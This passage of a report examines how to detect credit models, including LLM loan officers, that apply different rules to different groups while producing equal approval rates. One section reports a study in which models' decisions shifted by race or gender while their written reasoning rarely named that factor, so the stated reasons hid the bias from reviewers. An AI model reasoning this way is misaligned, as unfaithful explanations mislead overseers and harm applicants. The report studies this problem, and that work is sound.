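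They used 2,500 invented loan applications, written as short personal statements with financial details. Seven models played the part of a loan officer, reasoned step by step, and approved or rejected each application. The search for hidden factors was automatic:

- A language model read a small sample of the applications and suggested factors that might influence a biased person, such as gender, religion or writing style.
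- Another model wrote two versions of each application that differed in one factor.
- The researchers counted how often the decision changed in each direction, and tested whether the changes leaned one way more than chance would explain.
- A further model checked whether the factor appeared as a reason in the written reasoning. A factor counted as hidden if it did so in no more than 30 per cent of the pairs with different decisions.

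In one pair of applications given to Claude Sonnet 4, the applicant was a 55-year-old janitor with an income of $156,564 and a credit score of 567. The model rejected him when the application described him as Caucasian. In its reasoning, it described the income as "exceptionally high for a janitor" and raised the possibility of fraud. It approved him when the application described him as African American, and treated the same income as a strength. Ethnicity appeared as a reason in only 1.7 per cent of the pairs in which changing it changed the decision.

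A single pair proves little because the models' answers included some randomness, so the same application could get different decisions on two attempts. Averages over many pairs are stronger evidence. The table shows the hidden effects on loan approvals in percentage points, with a range where the study tested a factor in more than one way.

| Model | Gender | Race or religion | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
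| Gemma 3 12B | Women +2.1 | – | Fluent English +3.5, formal tone +3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | – | – | Fluent English +4.8, formal tone +4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Women +2.7 to +2.8 | – | Fluent English +2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Women +1.5 to +1.7 | – | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Women +2.1 | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | Women +2.2 | Racial minorities +2.0 to +2.2 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | Racial minorities +3.7 to +6.0, minority religions +3.7 | – |

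In many cases, a dash means that the factor appeared in the reasoning too often to count as hidden, so it may still have had an effect. Applicants' demographics appeared especially often in Grok's reasoning, sometimes only to be dismissed as irrelevant.

Every hidden gender effect favoured women and every hidden racial effect favoured minorities, in the loan tests and in similar tests of hiring and university admissions. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training against discrimination may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this. A model that approves a woman and rejects a man with the same application applies different rules to men and women. This goes further than the name experiment, in which Gemma carried racial information but did not use it.

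An ordinary outcome test could easily miss effects of this size. A gap of six percentage points brings the AIR below 0.8 only if the model approves less than 30 per cent of the favoured group. If a lender always uses white applicants or men as the comparison group, a model that favours minorities or women will tend to have an AIR above 1 and pass comfortably.

Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain applicants without revealing it. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and correctly set aside all 40 preferences that the model was told to state openly. The model that checked the reasoning agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 samples. Some published confidence intervals, such as the one for GPT-4.1's preference for women, include zero, but they are too wide because the formula assumes two unrelated samples and the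 applications were matched.

A bigger uncertainty is that the edits may have changed more than intended. A language model that rewrites an application to make the applicant sound female might also alter its tone. Another model screened the edits for such problems but probably missed some. The effects of fluent English and formal tone are also harder to interpret than those of gender, because a lender might defend a preference for clear applications, but language ability can be a proxy for national origin.

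For QwQ-32B, 96 of the 99 factors that had a statistically significant effect on loan decisions appeared openly in the written reasoning. A reviewer could therefore learn a lot from reading it, but would miss the race and gender effects in the table.

### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

Gemma 3 12B showed no racial gap when Tripathy and Buckmann changed only the applicant's name and required a one-letter answer. Arcuschin and colleagues ran their loan experiment on the same model five times, with longer applications and written reasoning, and found a hidden preference for women every time and for ethnic minorities in two of the five runs. Llama-3.1-8B also made equal decisions on Tripathy and Buckmann's pairs, but it was among the models that charged Black applicants slightly more in Cook and Kazinnik's experiment, which stated the applicant's race outright. Equal treatment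 in one of these tests is evidently weak evidence of equal treatment with a different prompt, a different way of indicating the applicant's group or a different kind of decision.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI on real mortgage applications with invented credit scores and racial labels added. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. When the researchers told their main model, GPT-4 Turbo, to use no bias, the gap in approvals disappeared, but the gap in interest rates only shrank from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. A tester who compared only approvals would have passed a model that still recommended higher rates for Black applicants.

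The direction of the effects also varies. Bowen and colleagues and Cook and Kazinnik found mostly worse terms for Black applicants, while Arcuschin and colleagues found hidden preferences for minorities in somewhat newer models. Changes in training may explain the difference, but the studies also used different applications and prompts, and Arcuschin and colleagues excluded effects that were explicit in the models' reasoning. The models that Tripathy and Buckmann and Arcuschin and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025. Developers have since released several newer generations, and a lender using one would need to test it with the lender's own instructions and documents.

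## Which tests can reveal different reasoning, and how reliable are they?

The hypothetical lender that judges group A on income and group B on credit history is a good trial case for these tests because it passes the usual outcome tests. A test for different rules should flag this lender but not one that applies a single rule to everyone.

### Matched pairs

The most direct approach is a matched-pair test. The tester must be able to run the model on invented applications, but doesn't need repayment records or data on any real person's race.

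If the tester submits all 2,000 of the lender's applications twice, once as group A and once as group B, the decision changes in 1,000 pairs. Half of those changes favour group A and half favour group B, so a tester who checks only whether the changes favour one group would pass the lender. Counting all the changes, or sorting the pairs by income and history, exposes the two rules. In a fixed scoring model, even one changed decision means that the changed detail affected the result, but a language model's answers may also vary at random.

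It is hard to decide which details of an application to change in a test. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) point out in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that a person's group can affect other details, such as occupation, so changing the group alone may not show what would happen to a real person. Testers can instead pair real people from different groups, but those people may differ in ways that the data don't record. An unrealistic application can still show what rule a model follows, because the tester can run any combination of details through the model. But if the tester changes address, occupation and income together, a different decision may reflect only the change in income.

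### Regressions that allow two rules

A tester who has only past decisions can use a regression in which the effect of each credit factor may differ by group:

approval = a + b·G + c·income + d·history + e·(G × income) + f·(G × history)

G is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Income is 1 if it is high and 0 otherwise, and history is 1 if it is long and 0 otherwise. For the lender with two rules, b is 0, as it was in the ordinary regression, but e is 1 and f is −1, so income counts only in group A and history only in group B.

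The test weakens when the tester has to guess people's groups. If one in five people under each label belongs to the other group, and the errors are unrelated to finances, e falls from 1 to 0.6. If the model uses a proxy for group, the tester can also hide the difference by controlling for the proxy. In the divided city, where the model applies one rule in the east and the other in the west, a regression that lets the effects of income and history vary by address will attribute the whole difference to address and none to group.

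False alarms are also likely. Suppose a model's score rises with everyone's income up to $60,000 and then stays flat. If most people in one group earn less than that and most in the other earn more, a straight-line regression will show that income matters only in the first group. With 50 inputs, the tester also has 50 differences to check, and two or three would probably look statistically significant by chance. An unusual result is therefore a reason to test that feature with matched pairs.

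### Tracing a gap to one input

When a model fails an outcome test, the lender will want to know which input is responsible. To find out, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, give every applicant the same value for one input, leave the other inputs unchanged and repeat the test. They do this for each value of the input. If any value makes the gap statistically insignificant, they call the input a "candidate variable".

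They first used the German Credit data, which cover 310 women and 690 men. Most of the six kinds of model trained without gender passed, but a neural network failed the comparison of approval rates (p ≈ 0.01). A decision tree also failed (p = 0.02), although its training settings differed only slightly from those of a tree that passed.

Six of the failing tree's 14 inputs were candidate variables: loan duration, credit history, loan purpose, savings, account status and whether the applicant had a telephone. Having a telephone was only weakly related to gender or default, so a lender that screened inputs one at a time would probably have kept it. But when Hurlin and colleagues treated everyone as having no telephone, the p-value rose to 0.52 and the AUC barely fell, from 0.839 to 0.833. Retraining the tree without savings still left a significant gap.

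They repeated the exercise on about 26,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, testing the models on people left out of training. One model approved men and women at significantly different rates. Giving everyone the same figure for a previous payment removed the significant gap and barely reduced accuracy.

However, a variable can easily qualify as a candidate. When the p-value starts at 0.02, a small change in the decisions can push it above 0.05, and there are many values to try for an input such as loan duration. Fixing a variable at one value can also close the gap by making the model useless. With account status fixed at one value, the German tree approved everyone, and the paper counts this as a pass.

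An input can also cause a gap between groups when the model applies the same rule to everyone. For example, if women have smaller savings on average, the method would flag savings, but that wouldn't be evidence of different rules.

The method has no gap to trace if approval rates are equal. Suppose the lender with two rules uses address to tell the groups apart, and the tester gives every applicant an address in the east. The income rule then applies to everyone, and the lender still approves half of each group. But 500 decisions change, all of them in group B. A tester could therefore adapt the method to work on models that pass, if they counted changed decisions instead of measuring the gap.

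Hurlin and colleagues also describe an "input accountability test", which can be used even if the model hasn't failed an outcome test. The tester predicts the outcome, such as default, from one input at a time and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated with group. If they are, the lender drops the input. Like other tests that check inputs individually, it can miss combinations of inputs that act as a proxy for group.

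### Splitting a denial gap into two parts

Lenders may deny one group more often because they treat similar applicants differently or because the applicants' finances differ. Causal mediation analysis tries to measure how much each contributes:

direct part = protected group's denial rate if it had the comparison group's finances − comparison group's denial rate

indirect part = protected group's denial rate with its own finances − its denial rate if it had the comparison group's finances

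Suppose a lender denies 8 per cent of white applicants with low debts and 28 per cent of those with high debts. For Black applicants, the figures are 10 and 30 per cent. If 80 per cent of white applicants but only half of Black applicants have low debts, the overall denial rates are 12 and 20 per cent. If 80 per cent of Black applicants had low debts too, their denial rate would be 14 per cent. Of the 8-percentage-point gap, 2 points are therefore direct and 6 are indirect, through the difference in debts.

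*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) applied this idea to 89,465 mortgage applications from New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0 per cent of the Black applicants and 9.5 per cent of the white ones. In the main estimates, which use a sample of 30,000 applications, the gap was 7.9 percentage points, of which 1.9 were direct and 6.1 indirect (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). Debt relative to income accounted for 2.4 points and credit scores for 1.6. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the direct part runs from 0.1 to 3.6 points, so the direct part could be close to zero.

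Whether the 1.9 points represent discrimination depends on assumptions that nobody can check from the data. One is that, within similar neighbourhoods, nothing unrecorded is related to race and also affects people's finances or the lender's decision, apart from the effects of race itself. Another is that no unrecorded fact affects both an applicant's finances and the decision. Rajamanickam states that the method allows for such facts, but the proof assumes there are none, because it treats the denial rate among people with certain finances as the rate anyone would face with those finances. Savings could easily make this wrong. People with large savings can borrow less relative to the value of the house, and lenders may also see them as safer. If Black applicants have smaller savings than white applicants with the same recorded finances, the calculation counts the effect of savings as part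 of the direct effect of race.

Rajamanickam also calculates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away the direct part. It would need a risk ratio of at least 1.68 with both race and denial, meaning roughly that it would be 1.68 times as common among Black applicants and make denial 1.68 times as likely. Rajamanickam treats values well above 2 as reassuring. At the lower end of the confidence interval, the same formula gives only about 1.1, so a very weak hidden factor would be enough.

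The credit scores are another weakness because the study had to estimate them, using interest rates for approved loans and the lender's stated reasons for denied ones. An applicant denied for poor credit may therefore receive a low estimated score because of the denial, and the analysis then uses that score to explain the denial.

The paper calls 1.9 points a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination, but its proof doesn't establish this. One step requires the risk of denial to curve upwards as finances worsen, and the next requires it to curve downwards. Both can hold only if the relationship is a straight line.

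Even with perfect data, mediation would miss the lender with two rules. The groups have the same finances and the differences in treatment cancel out, so the direct and indirect parts are both zero. If a model doesn't receive race and the tester counts all of its inputs as finances, mediation also finds no direct effect, as with a fully controlled regression. Mediation is more useful for describing why a gap exists across a mortgage market than for finding out how a particular model reasons.

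### Comparing explanations by group

Feature attribution comes closer to comparing reasons. The tester attributes each applicant's score to the model's input features and checks whether the same features matter in both groups, as in the earlier experiments with integrated gradients. This requires access to the model, and the results depend partly on the tester's choices.

One such choice is the reference applicant. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulated applicant who has recently fallen seriously behind on payments and is using 53 per cent of the available credit. When this applicant is compared with a broad sample of people who only just passed, the late payments contribute most to the poor score. When the comparison is with passing applicants who had more similar payment problems and used 27 per cent of their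 credit on average, the heavy use of credit contributes most, even though the applicant and the model are the same. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), data in tables rarely offer a neutral reference. Comparing each person with similar passing applicants can also give the two groups different references, so one rule can again look like two.

Results also differ between attribution methods. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared two popular ones, SHAP and LIME, on credit data. SHAP adds an applicant's features in many orders and averages how much each one changes the score. LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's scores for slightly altered versions of the applicant's data. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them differently, and LIME's top feature, owning a home, came eleventh under SHAP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026)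 argues that such differences often arise because the methods calculate different quantities.

Repeating the same method can also change the explanation. SHAP fills in missing features from a sample of other applicants, and each run may draw a different sample. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP twice on the same model and the same refused application from the German Credit dataset. The top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, current account status and credit history in the second.

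They then ran the method five times for each applicant, using random samples of 100 people. For one kind of neural network, the top feature differed in 42.9 per cent of comparisons between runs on the Give Me Some Credit data set. On German Credit, the same kind of network kept its usual top feature in about 96 per cent of runs, so instability varies a lot between data sets. Replacing the random sample with a fixed summary of the applicants made the runs agree more, but the top features then often differed from those calculated with all the data.

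Random sampling error matters most when the tester measures the distance between two people's explanations. The errors largely cancel out in an average over thousands of people, but a distance can't be negative, so error tends to increase it and can look like different reasoning. Generating each applicant's explanation twice would show how much of the distance is noise. Integrated gradients doesn't need random samples, so it avoids this problem.

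The type of model can also affect the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models on 24 data sets. When two models made identical predictions, their explanations attributed those predictions to different features more than a third of the time. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that a feature can matter to a prediction and still get a SHAP score of zero. A low score for a suspected proxy is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

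Explanations may also be less accurate for one group than for another. Methods such as LIME approximate the real model with a simpler one. Suppose the real model's average score is 60 in both groups, but the simpler model's average is 63 in one group and 58 in the other. The simpler model then has a five-point gap that the real model doesn't. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) proves that such a false gap equals the difference between the simpler model's average errors in the two groups. Popoola and Sheppard cite evidence that explanations are less accurate for minorities, possibly because the model and its explanation have fewer similar people to learn from. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) proposes testing whether the quality of explanations differs significantly between groups. A lender should run this test before interpreting differences between the explanations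 themselves.

Developers can also make a discriminatory model's explanations look fair.

### Does a decision have one reason?

More sampling can reduce some of these errors, but it can't settle what counts as a reason. An explanation is "faithful" if it accurately represents how the model behaves for a particular applicant. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines eight ways of measuring this. Two of them are sufficiency, which is whether the named features would support the decision by themselves, and comprehensiveness, which is whether the decision would lose support without them. The paper proves that these two criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

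Tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give opposite results for the same explanation, and both can be correct. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a high income or a long credit history, and an applicant has both. The high income is a good explanation by the standard of sufficiency, because it would have been enough for approval, but a poor one by the standard of comprehensiveness, because the lender would have approved the applicant without it.

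Overlapping inputs cause a similar problem. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of two identical records of the same late payment. The late payment predicts default, but neither record adds any information once the other is known. A tester who averages what each record adds when it comes first and when it comes second will give them equal credit. When several proxies carry the same information, a tester who removes them one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

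Shanklin and colleagues apply their argument to the notices that tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley calculation splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 each to short history and heavy use, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed reasons.

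This ambiguity can affect a comparison between groups. Suppose a second applicant, from another group, has the same record except for low credit use. The short history now adds nothing, so the Shapley calculation again gives late payments and inquiries, and the two applicants appear to have the same reasons. If the tester instead looks for the single corrections that would help most, the first applicant's reasons are short history and heavy credit use, while the second's are late payments and inquiries, even though the model applied the same rule to both.

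Once the tester has stated exactly what an explanation claims and which alternatives it compares, the model's behaviour determines whether the claim is true, so Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that all explanations are equally good. A tester comparing groups should therefore choose the question and the reference before seeing the results, and justify both.

The table shows how each test relates to the three senses of "reasoning differently." It also includes tests of a network's internal numbers, such as activation steering.

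| Test | What the tester needs | Different rules | One rule, different deciding features | Group information inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | A model to run on invented applications | Yes, with the right proxy and a count of all changes | No | No |
| Regression with group interactions | Decisions, credit factors and group | Often, but with false alarms | No | No |
| Tracing a gap to one input | A failed outcome test, the model and group | Only if they cause a gap | Partly: finds inputs behind the gap | No |
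| Causal mediation | Decisions, finances, group and untestable assumptions | Only if the differences don't cancel out | Partly: finds finances behind the gap | No |
| Attributions by group | The model, group and a reference | A clue, to confirm with matched pairs | Yes, for a stated question and reference | No |
| Tests of internal numbers | Full access to the network | Not by themselves | No | Yes |

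## If outcomes are equal, does different reasoning matter?

Suppose a lender runs these tests and finds that its model approves equal shares of two groups but applies different rules to each. Changing the model would take work and might make it less accurate, and an outsider comparing approval rates would see no disparity. Whether the lender should still change it depends on who loses under the different rules and whether the law forbids using them.

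### The case for judging a model by its decisions

An applicant approved for a car loan can buy the car whatever weight the model put on her income. Decisions and prices affect applicants directly, so a tester looking for harm has good reason to measure those first. Decisions are also easier to establish than the reasons for them. Two testers who count approvals will get the same number, but two who explain the same refusal may disagree because they chose different methods or reference applicants.

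In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) makes a legal argument for testing outcomes. Traditional lenders priced credit from a few facts, often with a loan officer's judgement, and fair lending law dealt mainly with which facts they could use. Gillis argues that regulating inputs no longer works for machine-learning models, which combine many inputs in ways people can't follow. She thinks it fails whether regulators ban protected characteristics as inputs, ban proxies as well, or allow only inputs on an approved list.

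Goldman Sachs faced a complaint that it had given a man a credit limit twenty times his wife's. In its defense, the bank relied on a ban on using protected characteristics, saying that its algorithms "do not know your gender". Gillis counters that a model can often infer such characteristics from other data.

To show this, Gillis simulated a mortgage lender, using a method she and Spiess had developed in *Big Data and Discrimination*. She used real applications from the Boston area, each with more than 40 variables. The data didn't show who defaulted, so she fitted a model of which applications lenders had refused and scaled its predictions to match published default rates. She then trained a machine-learning model on 2,000 applicants and used it to predict default for another 2,000.

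The other variables predicted whether an applicant was older than the area's median age with an AUC of 0.84, and marital status with an AUC of 0.9. Banning proxies didn't close the gap in median predicted risk between white and minority applicants either. When Gillis removed race and the ten variables most closely correlated with it, the gap only narrowed, partly because the model had fewer variables with which to tell any applicants apart.

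An approved list of inputs would probably contain the traditional ones, but many people have no traditional credit record. Gillis cites CFPB figures showing that in 2010 about 11 per cent of American adults had no credit record and another 8.3 per cent had one that a common scoring model couldn't score. Black and Hispanic consumers were more likely than white consumers to be in either group.

The defaults were simulated, so the study can't show how much real default risk differs between groups. The predictions of age and marital status don't have this weakness, since both were recorded in the data. They also support the case for examining a model's reasoning, because a model that can work out an applicant's age can apply different rules to young and old applicants.

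### When different reasoning helps

The same fact can mean different things in different groups. Gillis gives the example of a lender that can't observe applicants' ability, which affects their earnings, and uses college attendance instead. If universities discriminate against minority applicants, attendance is a poorer guide to ability in that group.

Suppose half of each group is able. Among white applicants, 80 per cent of the able and 20 per cent of the rest go to college. Discrimination halves these rates for minority applicants, to 40 and 10 per cent. In both groups, 80 per cent of graduates are able, so a degree is equally good evidence of ability. But among applicants without a degree, 20 per cent of white applicants and 40 per cent of minority applicants are able. A lender that ignores race and has mostly white borrowers in its data will assume that close to 20 per cent of all applicants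 without a degree are able, and so underestimate the minority applicants among them.

In Gillis's simulation, adding race to the model brought the two groups' predicted risks closer together. The model did this by weighing the same fact differently for each group, so requiring identical reasoning would have preserved the larger gap. Gillis doubts that a lender could legally use such a model, and she doesn't expect adding race to narrow the gap in every case.

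A model can also apply one rule to everyone and still rely on different features in different groups, for good reasons. Gillis cites a 2007 Federal Reserve report that found recent immigrants had lower credit scores than their loan repayment warranted. The report recommended that credit bureaus collect records of routine payments such as rent. If a lender added rent to its model, it might approve many immigrants based on their rent payments and most other people based on their past loans. To make the deciding features match across groups, the lender would have to drop the rent records, and some of those immigrants would then be denied loans.

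Gillis proposes that regulators test a lender's pricing formula on hypothetical borrowers before the lender uses it. They could check whether similar borrowers get the same price, and whether the formula widens or narrows the gaps between groups compared with the older way of pricing. Regulators would have to decide which facts make two borrowers similar, which Gillis regards as a question of values. If they counted every input that predicts default, any model without the protected characteristic would pass by definition. Even counting just credit scores would excuse any disadvantage that the scores already reflect.

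Comparing applicants with the same income and credit history can be a much stricter test than comparing approval rates. A regulator who does this will catch a lender that judges group A on income and group B on credit history, provided the regulator doesn't average the differences so that they cancel out. Gillis objects to regulating inputs, but her proposal leaves plenty of room for checking whether a model treats similar people alike.

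*Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability Under the Civil Rights Acts* takes the opposite view on inputs, warning that policies focused on outputs "may facilitate illegitimate discrimination". It proposes the input accountability test instead. The simulated employer that equalised hiring rates by favouring long hair is an example of this risk.

### Treating like cases alike

Popoola and Sheppard base their case for examining reasons on the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. They cite Leventhal (1980), who treats consistency across people and over time as a core part of a fair procedure.

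The lender with two rules violates this principle, because half of its applicants would have received a different decision if they had belonged to the other group. The approval rates match only because some of those applicants gain a loan while others lose one, and the extra loans don't help the people it turned away.

When a lender uses a different rule for each group, a person's group determines which parts of their record count, so two people with the same record can get different decisions. A defender of the lender could reply that any change of rule helps some applicants and hurts others. If a lender switched from judging everyone on income to judging everyone on history, 500 people in each group would get a different decision, and hardly anyone would call that discrimination. But either of those rules would give two people with the same record the same decision, whatever their group.

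The difference matters less for the other half of the applicants. People with both a high income and a long history get loans under either rule, and people with neither are refused. But the rule still affects what a refused person should do next. A higher income would get a refused applicant in group A a loan but wouldn't help one in group B.

The principle gives no reason to object when the same rule applies to everyone but different features decide the result for different people. It also gives little reason to object to a language model that holds racial information but makes the same decision whichever name is on the application, because the model treats nobody differently.

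### Equal outcomes may not last

Suppose a recession cuts the share of people with a high income from 50 to 35 per cent in both groups, while credit histories stay the same. The lender with two rules now approves 35 per cent of group A, which it judges on income, and still approves 50 per cent of group B. The AIR falls from 1.0 to 0.70, even though the lender hasn't changed its model and the recession hit both groups equally. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance can't reasonably explain the gap (z is about 6.8).

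If income and history are still unrelated, group A now contains 325 people with a low income and a long history. The lender refuses all of them and approves the 325 people in group B with the same record.

Applying a single rule to both groups doesn't guarantee stable results either. The lender that approves anyone with a high income or a long credit history might approve 600 of the 1,000 people in each group. In the first group, 500 of them have only the income and 100 have only the history, and in the second group these numbers are reversed. If three in ten of the high earners in each group lose their high incomes, the approval rate falls from 60 per cent to 45 per cent in the first group and 57 per cent in the second.

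| Lender's rule | Approvals before | Approvals after | AIR before | AIR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income for group A, history for group B | 50% and 50% | 35% and 50% | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Income for everyone, groups alike | 50% and 50% | 35% and 35% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Either income or history for everyone, groups with different strengths | 60% and 60% | 45% and 57% | 1.0 | 0.79 |

A lender that wants to know whether its results will last needs to know which features each group's approvals depend on, whether or not its rules are fair. It may be able to find out without feature attribution. For example, it could lower the incomes of some applicants in each group in last year's applications, run the model again and compare approval rates. Gillis's hypothetical borrowers could serve the same purpose.

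Regular monitoring of outcomes would catch the gap, but only after the lender had refused more people. Testing the model on altered applications gives earlier warning, but only of the changes the tester thinks to try. It is unclear how often such a gap would appear in real models. Popoola and Sheppard didn't test how their results would change under different economic conditions.

### Is different reasoning disparate treatment?

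Popoola and Sheppard make the stronger legal claim that different reasoning behind the same outcome "constitutes disparate treatment under ECOA". They write that the ban on different underwriting standards "maps precisely" onto this category. In support, they cite the Act as a whole rather than a particular provision or court case.

Regulation B is more specific. The CFPB's *§ 1002.4 General rules* forbids a creditor to "discriminate against an applicant on a prohibited basis" in any aspect of a credit transaction. The Federal Reserve's version of the regulation, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines discriminating as treating an applicant "less favorably than other applicants". The CFPB copied that version with only minor changes when it took over most of the rules in 2011.

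An applicant who alleges disparate treatment would have to show that the lender treated them worse than someone else because of a protected characteristic. The lender can defend itself by giving a legitimate reason, but the defense fails if that reason is a pretext.

If the lender with two rules chooses between them based on applicants' sex, Popoola and Sheppard are very likely right that it breaks the law. A woman it refuses but would have approved as a man has plainly received less favourable treatment. The CFPB commentary covers the criteria lenders use to judge creditworthiness, and its example of a lender that relaxes its standards only for a non-minority applicant is close to this case. Equal approval rates wouldn't excuse the refusal. The Senate report on the 1976 amendments, which the CFPB quotes in its 2026 rule, said courts could look at effects "as well as the creditor's motives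 or conduct in individual transactions".

The lender also probably could not defend itself by proving that income predicts repayment better for men and credit history predicts it better for women. Gillis explains that the law bars the use of some characteristics even when they predict default, so statistical support is unlikely to be a defence for using a protected characteristic.

The law is harder to apply to the pairs in Popoola and Sheppard's category, because both people get the same prediction. In their main illustration, the model approves one applicant for her credit score and income, and the other for his employment history and collateral. If both get the same loan on the same terms, it is hard to say which one the lender treated less favourably. The best support for their claim is a broader sentence in the commentary, under which a practice that "treats applicants differently on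 a prohibited basis" is illegal. But in all four of the commentary's examples, someone is treated worse, such as by being given less information or asked for more documents.

The pair may still be useful as evidence. If the model weighs credit scores for women and employment history for men, it probably refuses a woman with a low score and a long employment history whom it would have approved as a man. She has the better legal claim, and a matched-pair test could find her.

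A disparate treatment claim fails when one rule applies to everyone. An applicant who would get the same answer if they belonged to the other group hasn't been treated differently because of their group. Popoola and Sheppard's score can also be high in such cases, so a high score can't establish disparate treatment.

### If the model never sees group

Under the CFPB commentary, disparate treatment is illegal whether or not anyone consciously intended to discriminate. A loan officer who asks minority applicants for extra documents out of habit can therefore break the law. But most lenders keep protected characteristics out of their models, and a neutral criterion, such as an address, counts as disparate treatment only if somebody deliberately used it as a proxy for one of them.

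In the divided city, the decision tree uses income for people in the east and history for people in the west. If a lender built the tree to treat the two groups differently, it committed disparate treatment. If the split came from ordinary fitting, and nobody meant address to stand in for group, it probably didn't.

A disparate impact claim wouldn't cover this case, even for mortgages, where the doctrine still applies. The claimant must first show a disparity, and the tree approves half of each group. A lender whose model applies different rules to the two groups would therefore probably not be liable under either doctrine, as long as the proxy was accidental and the approval rates stayed equal.

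The lender's position may change once it discovers the effect of using the address. Knowing about an effect isn't the same as intending it, but a lender that keeps the address anyway will find it harder to argue that it isn't using the address as a proxy, which gives lenders a reason not to investigate.

Developers who train a model to equalise approvals across groups could also be at legal risk, because they do intend to change those groups' results. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability Under the Civil Rights Acts* warns that some proposed fairness corrections are unlikely to be legally valid.

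### What refusal notices can reveal

American lenders already have to examine a model's reasons when they refuse an application, even if approval rates are equal across groups. They must send the applicant an adverse action notice that lists the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues argue that both the regulation and the purposes of the law behind it require those reasons to reflect the real basis of the decision. A refused applicant needs true reasons to correct a mistake in their record or decide what to improve.

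When a model has many inputs, the lender needs a way to choose which reasons to list. Shanklin and colleagues examine a US bank's proposal, which fixes the number of reasons and ranks the possible notices by their average contribution under a version of the Shapley calculation. They find that the purpose of the notices justifies some choices in this procedure but leaves others open.

Notices could help a lender find different rules if it counted the stated reasons for each group. The lender with two rules refuses 500 people in each group. Accurate notices would give low income as the reason for all 500 refusals in group A and a short credit history for all 500 in group B.

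But a lender with a single rule could produce the same notices. Suppose it requires everyone to have both a high income and a long history. In each group, 500 people have both. The other 500 in group A have a long history but a low income, and the other 500 in group B have a high income but a short history. Every notice in group A would again list low income, and every notice in group B would list a short history.

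A tester has to look at the approved applications to tell the two lenders apart, and those don't produce refusal notices. The lender with two rules approves 250 people in group A with a short history, while the lender with one rule approves nobody with a short history. A tester also couldn't detect the situation in Popoola and Sheppard's illustration from refusal notices, because the model approves both applicants.

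A notice can also be true and still leave out a proxy. In the divided city, the lender refuses an applicant in the west who has a high income and a short credit history. "Short credit history" is an accurate reason, because she would have got the loan with a longer one. She would also have got it with an address in the east, so by the same standard her address is a reason too. If the notice lists only her credit history, she can't tell from it that the lender approves people with the same record in the east.

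## What have supervisors said about outcome tests and what should be added to them?

US bank supervisors have written about credit models in two easily confused sets of documents, model risk guidance and fair lending manuals. Popoola and Sheppard write that model risk practices, including those in the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 letter, "evaluate models primarily through outcome-based disparate impact testing". If so, supervisors would have been relying on tests that a lender can pass while using different rules for each group.

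### What the model risk guidance covers

The Federal Reserve used SR 11-7 to send banks the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks. Their guidance doesn't mention disparate impact or fair lending at all. It divides validation into three parts, none of which involves comparing groups:

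- To evaluate conceptual soundness, the validator reviews the model's design, the evidence for each variable, and whether the data resemble the bank's own customers.
- In ongoing monitoring, the bank checks that the model still works as its customers and the economy change. It also studies overrides, which are cases where staff reverse the model's decision.
- In outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's predictions with what later happened.

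Popoola and Sheppard may have taken "outcomes analysis" to mean an outcome test for discrimination. Their description fits fair lending departments better. One lender told Black and colleagues that its riskiest models get "a full disparate impact analysis", but that analysis is a separate review under different laws.

Validation under the 2011 guidance comes closer to examining a model's reasoning than comparing approval rates does. The two agencies recommended sensitivity analysis, in which a validator changes the inputs and observes how the output responds. They also suggested changing several inputs at once, because this can reveal unexpected interactions.

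That advice would help with the decision tree in the divided city, which uses income to decide on applicants in the east and credit history to decide on those in the west. The tree approves half of the applicants whether a validator changes all their addresses to the east or to the west, so address seems to have no effect on the approval rate. But if the validator changes address and income together, they will see that a higher income helps only in the east. They can find this without knowing anyone's race.

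The validator might not object to the interaction. If income predicts repayment better in the east, the interaction makes the model more accurate, which a validator would welcome. Someone would still have to notice that address stands in for group. Under the 2011 guidance, banks should identify and justify any "data proxies", but the term refers to data that substitute for something the bank can't measure directly, not to stand-ins for race or sex.

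### The 2026 revision

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026 with a shorter version, SR 26-2. Popoola and Sheppard published their paper the following month, so the guidance they criticise was no longer in force.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
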